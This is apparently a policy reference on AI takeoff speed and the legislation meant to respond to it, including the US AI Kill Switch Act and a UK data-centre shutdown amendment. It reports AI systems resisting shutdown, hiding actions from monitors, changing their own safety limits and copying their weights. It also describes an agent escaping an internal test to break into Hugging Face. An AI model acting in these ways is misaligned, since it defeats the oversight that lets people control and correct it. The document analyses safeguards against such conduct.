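# Balancing AI policy asks for sudden and gradual takeoff

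## Sudden and gradual takeoff, and when a policy can help

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers think this would take months or less, while others expect years or decades. The length matters for AI law because some measures take effect faster than others. A government with the power to shut down an AI system can use that power within days. Liability for harm and technical standards work through courts and committees, and may take years to change what companies do. Advocates with small staffs and few meetings with legislators cannot press for everything, so they have to decide how much effort to give each kind of measure.

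### What the terms mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual terms for takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead count anything up to a few months as fast, and years or decades as slow.

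*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. Christiano thought the second more likely because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will already transform the economy and military power. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would seem very fast to a finance ministry.

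Neither scale compares takeoff with the time lawmaking takes, so this section defines its terms that way. A *sudden takeoff* lasts from weeks to about a year, which is too short for ordinary lawmaking. A *gradual takeoff* lasts several years or more, which leaves time to see harms and correct the rules. A two-year takeoff falls between them, because a legislature in a hurry might pass one bill but would have little time to amend it.

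*Timelines*, which are estimates of when takeoff starts, are a separate matter and vary widely. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, collects several, though they use different thresholds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to some point after 2050. The essay's own forecast, for AI with transformative effects on the world, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to a hundred years away.

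A short timeline does not imply a sudden takeoff. Suppose a company builds a roughly human-level system in 2028, but each further step needs new chip factories and power stations, so systems far beyond human ability arrive only in 2038. The timeline is short, but the takeoff lasts ten years. Now suppose human-level AI arrives in 2045 and improves its own software so well that it far exceeds human ability four months later. Advocates starting in 2026 would have two years to prepare and a decade to react in the first case, but nineteen years to prepare and almost no time to react in the second.

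### How AI could speed up AI research

The case for a sudden takeoff rests mostly on AI systems being able to do AI research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, describe an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems become able to design and build more capable AI systems, and progress might then accelerate and capabilities rise rapidly. In the classic version, this happens through software. Better algorithms produce better AI, which finds even better algorithms, without the delay of building factories.

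*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop would keep itself going. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. Higher efficiency makes the next model more capable, and a more capable model finds more ways to improve efficiency. The paper describes each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. It multiplies the elasticities around the loop, then adds the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, since existing ideas can make the next ones easier or harder to find. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no additional staff or chips. At exactly 1, progress grows at a steady exponential rate, and below 1, the growth rate falls and the burst fades.

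There are good reasons to think a burst of progress would not last. Researchers have to test ideas on expensive computers, and one estimate that the economists cite says 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If cleverness can't easily replace experiments, smarter AI researchers will still have to wait for chips. AI may also help with only part of the work. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI reduces one's use to zero, the total halves and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. To outside observers, its first months could look just like the start of a sudden takeoff.

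The loop also needs no customers, which matters for policy. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones that produce economic value, and only the narrow ones feed the loop. A developer could therefore go through much of a sudden takeoff in *internal use*, running its models inside the company before or without releasing them. Christiano's economic test could show little change during this time, and a law triggered by release could apply too late. In a second kind of loop, customers pay for better AI, and the revenue buys more chips, which are used to produce still better AI. The economists expect that loop to be slower. A takeoff that depended on it would probably be more gradual and more visible.

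### Evidence on speed in 2026

AI companies already report some acceleration. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. It adds that it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and that reaching it is not inevitable. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, put their productivity gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic's document on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives roughly 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who gather these and other self-reported figures, find the sizes hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

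They then make a rough calculation of whether the loop sustains itself. It multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research, which they set at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year.
- The effect of efficiency on capability, about 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability.
- The effect of capability on research effort, which nobody has measured well.

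For the product to exceed 1, the third number must be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a one-point rise in the index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive. The economists estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which puts the loop at about 0.6 of the strength it needs. They think the loop is getting stronger.

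The threshold is uncertain. The economists list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. The threshold would rise if total research effort has grown much faster than the calculation assumes, because each unit of effort would then produce less progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists called the calibration very loose. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

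Other researchers doubt how much AI agents add. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from a common observation, shared by the mathematician Terence Tao, that AI now contributes to frontier research on its own but solves only the easiest problems. If so, the easy gains will run out. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that limits of some kind would eventually turn any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, though they say it is unknown at what point those limits would start to bind. They suggest that society may face a series of transformative changes rather than a single one. That would look more like a gradual takeoff, but it would still be fast, since they estimate from the past decade's trends that AI's effective computing power grows about tenfold a year.

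Luuk (2026) is a more thorough sceptic. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, he argues that intelligence achieves little without knowledge, which often requires slow experiments, and control, meaning the set of actions an agent can carry out. In his simulations, an intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test takes as long as it would for any other agent. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where each test ran a hundred times faster. Compulsory authorisation steps in the digital setting cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

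Some of this follows from the set-up, since Luuk assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, and he does not offer the simulation as an empirical model of real AI systems. He also exempts purely digital domains with quick tests and weak safeguards, and much of AI research is digital, even if large experiments take time. The "fast" takeoff he argues against lasts between minutes and a couple of weeks, so his argument does not rule out a takeoff of ten months. His case is stronger on how soon an AI system could do great damage in the physical world than on how soon AI could improve.

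On present evidence, the loop probably does not sustain itself yet, but nobody can confidently rule out that it soon will. That is too little evidence to justify planning for only a sudden or only a gradual takeoff.

### The timing test

In either a sudden or a gradual takeoff, a measure can fail because it comes too late, depending on its lead time and response time. *Lead time* is the time from the start of a campaign until a rule or power is in force and usable. *Response time* is the time from a warning sign until a rule already in force affects the AI system or its developer. This reference uses its own timing test, which is not a standard one. Under this test, a measure helps only if it is in force before takeoff ends and its response time is shorter than the time left.

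Two hypothetical policies are both in force when takeoff begins. The first lets an official order a developer to stop a system, and the order takes effect in five days. Under the second, regulators take three years to investigate a harm, revise a rule and make companies comply. A clear warning sign appears one month into takeoff.

| Policy | Six-month takeoff (five months left) | Ten-year takeoff (nine years and eleven months left) |
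|---|---|---|
| Order that acts in five days | Passes | Passes |
| Rule that acts in three years | Fails by more than two and a half years | Passes, with time for three full rounds of correction |

The quick order passes in both columns, but the slower rule may still be the better policy in a gradual takeoff. Stopping one system does little about harms that many companies each add to in small amounts, and regulators can improve the slower rule each time they use it.

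The result changes if neither policy exists yet. Suppose takeoff starts two years from now and each campaign needs four years. A six-month takeoff ends after two and a half years, too early for either policy to help, including the five-day order. A ten-year takeoff ends in year twelve, eight years after both policies come into force, so both can help. Four years is a plausible figure for the United States. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, long enough in his view for AI to go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. He runs Anthropic and was arguing for particular legislation, but few people familiar with Congress would call the estimate unfair. The usefulness of an emergency power in a sudden takeoff therefore depends mostly on whether a government already has it.

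Internal use makes the test harder to pass because officials may learn of an acceleration later than the developer does. If a developer notices it in the first month of a six-month takeoff and officials learn of it in the fifth, they have one month left instead of five. That is enough time for an order that takes five days, but not for one that first needs six weeks of hearings. Even the five-day order depends on somebody telling officials about the acceleration. A measure that passes the test may still fail, because officials may misread the warning or a developer may ignore the order.

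The test has one important exception, which is that a rule can change behaviour before anyone uses it. A developer that expects lawsuits, for instance, may tighten its security years before a court hears a case. Response time then matters much less, because the effect comes before the warning sign. But the developer must still believe that somebody will be able to enforce the rule later. A company that expects takeoff to be over before any penalty arrives has less reason to care.

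The measures that governments have passed or proposed differ widely on both intervals. Emergency shutdown powers let officials order a system off at once. Testing and licensing before release keep a model from customers until an examiner has approved it. Liability makes developers pay for harm that has already happened. Technical standards turn general legal duties into specifications that engineers can follow. Incident reporting requires developers to tell officials when something has gone wrong. Some bills combine quick measures with slow ones. A government can also draft an emergency law before a crisis and keep it ready.

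## Emergency shutdown powers: the US AI Kill Switch Act and the UK data-centre amendment

Of the measures legislators proposed in 2026, emergency shutdown powers come closest to the five-day order in the timing test. Members of the US Congress proposed such a power in a standalone bill, and British MPs and peers tried to add one to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed both.

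### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would give emergency shutdown powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the federal cybersecurity agency.

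The bill covers few companies. An AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

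The revenue test could temporarily exempt a new developer. A company that launched its first large model in March 2027 would have no revenue from it in 2026, so the bill might not cover the company until January 2028, however fast its sales grew. A ten-month takeoff could be over by then. Developers that already sell large models would fall under the bill from the start.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. The company would operate the switch itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers.

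The Secretary must also consider requiring milder steps for when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. For instance, if a model began attacking other computers, its developer could remove its ability to run code but still let customers use it for translation.

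An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its model weights, the numbers that a copy of the model needs to run.

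Only the second of these requires anyone to have suffered harm. A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order action proportionate to it, up to a full shutdown. The company must comply "as soon as practicable", keep the model's weights and records, and confirm that it has carried out the order, which officials then check.

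The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a full year's qualifying revenue after 25 days.

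### How the bill would work in a sudden takeoff

Suppose the bill is in force and a six-month takeoff begins. One month in, a model that customers use starts hiding its actions from its developer's monitoring software. The developer reports this on the last permitted day, the Secretary takes three days to consult and decide, and the developer needs two more to comply. The order takes effect 20 days after the warning sign. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision or the developer's compliance, so either could take longer, but more than four months of the takeoff would remain to absorb delays.

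The trigger is more of a problem, because it depends on how an AI system behaves, not on how capable it is. A system could start an intelligence explosion by multiplying the speed of its developer's research while obeying every instruction and concealing nothing. No covered incident would have occurred, so the Secretary could not order anything. Many people would find that reasonable, since the alternative is to let an official stop a company's work because it is going well. But the bill does not address the speed of a takeoff, which some advocates fear in itself.

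Some supporters describe the power more broadly than the bill does. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. In the bill, "credible risk" appears only in the passage on the milder steps that companies may have to prepare. The emergency order requires an incident that "has occurred". However, concealment or sabotage counts as an incident even if nobody has been harmed, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

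Penalties may also deter developers less in a sudden takeoff. The fine for defying an order for six months would be at most about $3.6 billion, and a developer that expected to gain a large lead over everyone else in that time might be willing to pay it. The Secretary can impose a fine only after giving notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The Attorney General could go to court sooner, and a judge's order would probably worry executives more than the fine.

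### Models that customers never see

The hardest case for the AI Kill Switch Act is a takeoff involving models that a developer uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. On that reading, the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model, even if thousands of copies of it are doing its developer's research.

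The wording can also be read more broadly. The definition of covered technology refers only to the cost of computing, while the tests about customers and revenue are in the definition of a covered company. A developer that qualifies because of one popular model might therefore have to keep the shutdown abilities for its unreleased models as well. A company that sold nothing would not be covered on either reading. A company that kept its best system for itself and sold only small models might not be covered either, if each model's computing costs were too low for it to count as covered technology.

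A second gap is that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is useful because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests so that they can correct it, and they would look less hard if each discovery could bring a shutdown order. But much of the evidence of danger also comes from tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, supported the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If those models did the same in another controlled test after the bill became law, the Secretary could not respond with an order.

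It is unclear whether the bill's testing exclusion would cover the Hugging Face breach, even though Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to it. The breach began inside an internal evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model. Government lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agent got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agent was still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast lists the question as open.

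However, the exclusion doesn't cover everything that happens inside a company. An agent that writes code or runs experiments for its developer is doing ordinary work, but if it copied its own weights without permission, that would be a covered incident if the bill applied to the model.

The Secretary could settle part of this by rule. The text before the US House requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to weigh include a model's capabilities, how the company deploys it, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security. The Secretary could use these factors to cover unreleased models, although a court might doubt that an "update" can remove the customer test altogether.

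The Secretary would have to make any such rule before takeoff. Federal rulemaking usually involves public notice and comment and takes months, so a Secretary who waited for signs of acceleration would probably finish too late. The Secretary also has no power to update the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could narrow the testing exclusion. Advocates who expect a sudden takeoff could ask for two changes, each a few lines long, while the bill is still in committee. The first would apply the shutdown duties to any model above the cost threshold, released or not. The second would end the testing exclusion as soon as a system acts outside its test environment.

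Even with those changes, officials would still have to find out what was happening. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony, but would first need a reason to ask. An order might also need to do more than the four listed abilities allow. Stopping inference would halt AI systems that were doing research, but none of the four abilities expressly covers training the next model. The Secretary's power to order other proportionate action might cover training, but a developer could contest that.

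### The bill's prospects

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu had told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If Congress does not, he will have to introduce it again.

Lieu will be better placed to promote the Kill Switch Act from January, when Democrats take control of the House. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. But according to Broadband Breakfast, two of his other AI bills have not had a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. One is a whistleblower bill that he cosponsors, which went to committee in May 2025. The other is a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals that he and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in April 2026. The Kill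 Switch Act is shorter and easier to explain, and Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. It would still need the Senate and the president, though, and if Congress took all of 2027 to pass it, the first rules would be due in the spring of 2028. If a sudden takeoff began before then, the federal government might have no shutdown power.

### The British amendment

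The British proposal would have added a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattack. In January, PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, raised the risks of autonomous systems in its written evidence on the bill (PauseAI UK, 2026). In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the amendment with ControlAI's backing. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives, a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent.

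The UK amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Requiring regulations adds to the lead time, since nobody could use the power until Parliament had passed the bill and ministers had written the regulations.

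Under the British amendment, an emergency would exist if the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. That risk could be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The American bill is easier to trigger for some events, because a single act of concealment is enough. But the British test lets officials act earlier, on a reasonable belief about harm that has yet to happen.

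The UK amendment would require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. The American bill requires no exercises, so a company could assure Homeland Security that it was able to shut its model down, then discover in a crisis that an essential service failed when it tried. A drill could find such a defect in an afternoon. The bill would also excuse a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrected it within 30 days of finding it, and 30 days is a sixth of a six-month takeoff.

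Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports two reasons that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, gave for the amendment: to stop people from using British data centres for cyberattacks, and to let the government intervene if it had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in the UK. Sobel's text serves the first purpose much better than the second. It would cover an AI system only if the operator had made it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A developer's secret internal model would not qualify, and without a qualifying system there would be no emergency and no power to close the data centre.

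Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled an amendment in the House of Lords that covers models in internal use more clearly than the American bill does. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 14 August. Under his wording, an emergency can arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public can use it. Officials could then close the data centre even if they had no power over the model itself. However, an AI system would still have to help compromise a network first, so a quiet acceleration inside a company would not trigger the shutdown power.

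| | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK clause, Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can order | Measures from a slowdown to a full shutdown of an AI system | Shutdown of a data centre or a widely deployed AI system |
| Event required | A covered incident that has occurred | Reasonable belief that AI has helped compromise networks and poses a catastrophic risk |
| Model in internal use | Unclear | Officials can close the data centre |
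| Emergency exercises | None required | Regular |
| Report to legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |
| Legal challenge | Appeals court, within 60 days | High Court, which can cancel enforcement measures and award compensation |
| Heaviest penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Automatic end date | None | None |

### Why the British government refused

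The House of Commons debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June, along with many others, but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes that day, all on other proposals, which were defeated. The bill then went to the Lords without a shutdown power.

Clement-Jones argued there for a "vital safety net", stressing that it was a last resort. The government rejected his proposal on 11 September. A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said the companies were responsible for safety and pointed to the work of the government's AI Security Institute. Officials were still considering narrower measures.

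In October, ministers tabled their own amendment, intended to help the government learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. This amendment is a measure for a gradual takeoff. Further regulations and an industry consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers were still corresponding with a Lords committee about the bill at the end of October, but a shutdown clause that the government opposes has little chance of surviving in the Commons, where the government has a majority.

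The government is right about the limits of British law. The companies most likely to start a takeoff are American, and an order from London would at most shut down their British operations, which they could move abroad. In *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026), industry critics make the related complaint that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Still, the government's reply doesn't deal with Miotti's first case. If an AI system were attacking British hospitals from a data centre near London, switching off that data centre would be useful regardless of what happened in the US.

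A better reason for caution is that closing a general-purpose data centre run by Amazon or Microsoft could cut off government departments and businesses that had nothing to do with the emergency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said in the June debate that the two companies together hold 70% to 80% of the UK's public cloud market (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Closing one of the specialised AI data centres that Sobel described in his speech would do less damage. The American approach avoids much of this problem because it targets a single AI system and starts with milder steps.

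### Is a shutdown order the wrong tool?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the main case against the American bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He said that, by most accounts, the system in the Hugging Face breach did what people had directed it to do and found security flaws along the way. That raises real security concerns, but he does not think it shows that a compulsory kill switch is the right answer. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely that officials would misuse it.

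He has a point about speed, since a cyberattack can be over in hours and a company would have 15 days to report it. An order also can't recall a model that has already copied itself elsewhere, or one whose weights anyone can download. But a takeoff lasts weeks or months, and much of the danger would come from what the system did after the first intrusion. An order that came too late to stop that intrusion could still prevent later ones. Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

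Thierer's second worry is a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This can happen, especially if the minimum is a written assurance that nobody tests. The British exercises would help, because a company that fails a drill can't treat its paperwork as proof of safety. It is also hard to see what higher standard the bill would undermine. According to Lieu's office, no law currently requires developers to be able to shut their models down, and it isn't obvious that customers choose between AI models on that basis.

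Thierer also warns that American rules don't bind Chinese developers and could leave US companies behind. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers that can control their agents to win customers in markets where mistakes are expensive. That may be true of the ability to shut a system down, but it is less clearly true of the government's power to order a shutdown, since customers may hesitate to build a business on a system that the government can switch off. For most developers, keeping a shutdown mechanism would cost little compared with the $100 million or more that they spend on computing for each covered model. A long shutdown during a race with China would cost far more, and the bill leaves that decision to the Secretary.

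### Limits on emergency powers

The fear of abuse is older than the AI debate. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" would have given the federal government emergency control over networks. Its supporters dropped it partly because critics feared that it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. A switch can also attract attackers. British MPs in the June debate worried about kill switches in imported Chinese equipment, and one said Norway and Denmark had discovered them in hundreds of buses. Under the American bill, each company keeps its own switch, so an intruder who got into Homeland Security's computers could not turn off every large model at once, though an official with bad motives could still order a shutdown.

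The libertarian Cato Institute has set out how to limit such powers in advance, focusing on those of state governors. State emergency laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Under many of them, a governor who declares an emergency can suspend other statutes, restrict movement and seize private property. Cato wants legislatures to set the limits for AI before anyone is tempted to use these powers, and it cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning.

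During the pandemic, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits. These changes all came after governors had used the powers, and Cato argues that the timing made the reforms reactive and more partisan than necessary.

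Its proposals for AI begin with an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, perhaps 14 days. If approved, it would run for a fixed term, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones. Cato says none of this would stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a crisis.

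The Kill Switch Act meets some of these conditions. Its list of incidents is fairly specific, and an order applies to one company and must be proportionate. But the Secretary alone decides whether an incident has occurred, with no independent finding. An order has no end date, and the duty to report to Congress has no deadline. A Secretary could shut down a company's main product and leave it off for months while the appeals court considered the case.

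Adding Cato's limits would make the bill safer, but two of them could backfire in a sudden takeoff. Cato says that a developer's own warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. If the takeoff involves a system used only inside the company, that warning may be the only evidence, and an outside body would need existing access to the company to check it quickly. Under the 14-day limit, the order would lapse and the AI system could start again if Congress failed to vote in time, perhaps because of an unrelated dispute. A longer first term, such as 60 days, would give Congress more time and still prevent a permanent emergency.

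Having no purpose-built power is also risky, because officials in a crisis will use whatever law they have. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in 2026 to shut down two Anthropic models. Onwurah described the action against one of them, Fable 5, as a withdrawal of access from foreign nationals, which is narrower than a shutdown. On either account, the government used a law written for another purpose. A governor's power to seize property would be a much blunter substitute. People who worry about abuse therefore have some reason to prefer a narrow AI statute with firm limits to no statute.

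### Shutdown powers in a gradual takeoff

If takeoff lasts ten years, officials will probably have many chances to use a shutdown power, mostly for incidents far short of catastrophe. The milder steps would then be more useful than a full shutdown. A regulator could have a developer disable one dangerous capability, observe the effects and use what it learned to respond better next time. The British clause would also require operators to investigate each emergency and correct its causes before reopening. These investigations would be much more useful over ten years than in a takeoff that ended before the first one was finished.

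The yearly update of the American definitions also matters more over a long period. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and computing prices stayed the same, in two years a developer could match a model that costs $100 million to train today for about $11 million, far below the bill's threshold. The Secretary could lower the threshold as costs fell, but the bill would then cover more companies, including smaller ones.

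Shutdown gets harder as AI spreads. After five years of gradual takeoff, banks, hospitals and power companies might all depend on the same few models, and a Secretary would hesitate to turn one off over an incident that had hurt nobody. Companies could reduce that problem by keeping an earlier version ready as a replacement, which is one of the steps the Secretary must consider requiring. The chance of abuse also rises, because over ten years several administrations would hold the power.

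The technical ability to shut a model down, with regular drills, is therefore close to a low-regret measure, one worth having whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. It requires little of developers and gives officials no new power over them. The government's authority to order a shutdown is most valuable in a sudden takeoff, when legislators have no time to pass anything else. In a gradual takeoff, they could add this authority after the first serious incidents, but judging by the pandemic reforms, they would probably write better limits if they acted sooner.

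## Testing and licensing before release: Anthropic's 2026 proposal and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Licensing requires a developer to wait for an official's approval, while a shutdown power lets the developer carry on until an official steps in. The difference could matter a great deal in a sudden takeoff, because under licensing even slow or poorly informed officials would hold a model back until they approved it.

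### How licensing works

A threshold, usually based on the amount of computing used in training, determines which models need a licence. The developer or an outside examiner tests the model for particular dangers. An authority then studies the results and can approve the model, attach conditions such as limits on who may use it, or refuse the licence.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this "approval regulation" and describe three American precedents. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from early research to monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The nuclear approach applied to AI would require permission before training a model and again before using it.

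The idea became prominent in AI policy in 2023. That May, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he wanted a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale. The same year, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Congress did not create such an agency. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

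### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, together with Amodei's essay. The company had previously asked mainly for transparency laws, but now it wanted compulsory testing. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and writes that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards. The framework recommends some provisions outright, but it is less definite than a bill and offers a range of options for how to stop an unsafe model.

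The rules would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would close a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act by covering companies with large research budgets that sell nothing and keep their best models for themselves.

Anthropic's framework would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The last is the most relevant to a sudden takeoff. A model that greatly sped up its developer's research while obeying every instruction would not trigger the Kill Switch Act, but under the framework the developer would have to assess that ability and report on it.

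The developer would run its own tests first. It would publish the results when it released a significantly more capable model, and would publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to start engaging an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

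A government agency would then examine this material. It could act if a required document was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

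The framework is less like aviation regulation than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but the framework doesn't require an AI developer to wait for agency approval before release. The agency's power is closer to the FAA's power to ground a fleet after finding a defect. Legislators who wanted a true licence would have to add a waiting period.

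Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent the agency from abusing this power. One option is to make it go to court for each remedy, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe is imminent. Another is to bar it from acting on its own risk assessment. This would guard against political favouritism, but if the developer and the evaluator were both too optimistic, officials who disagreed could do nothing.

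### Voluntary review by the White House

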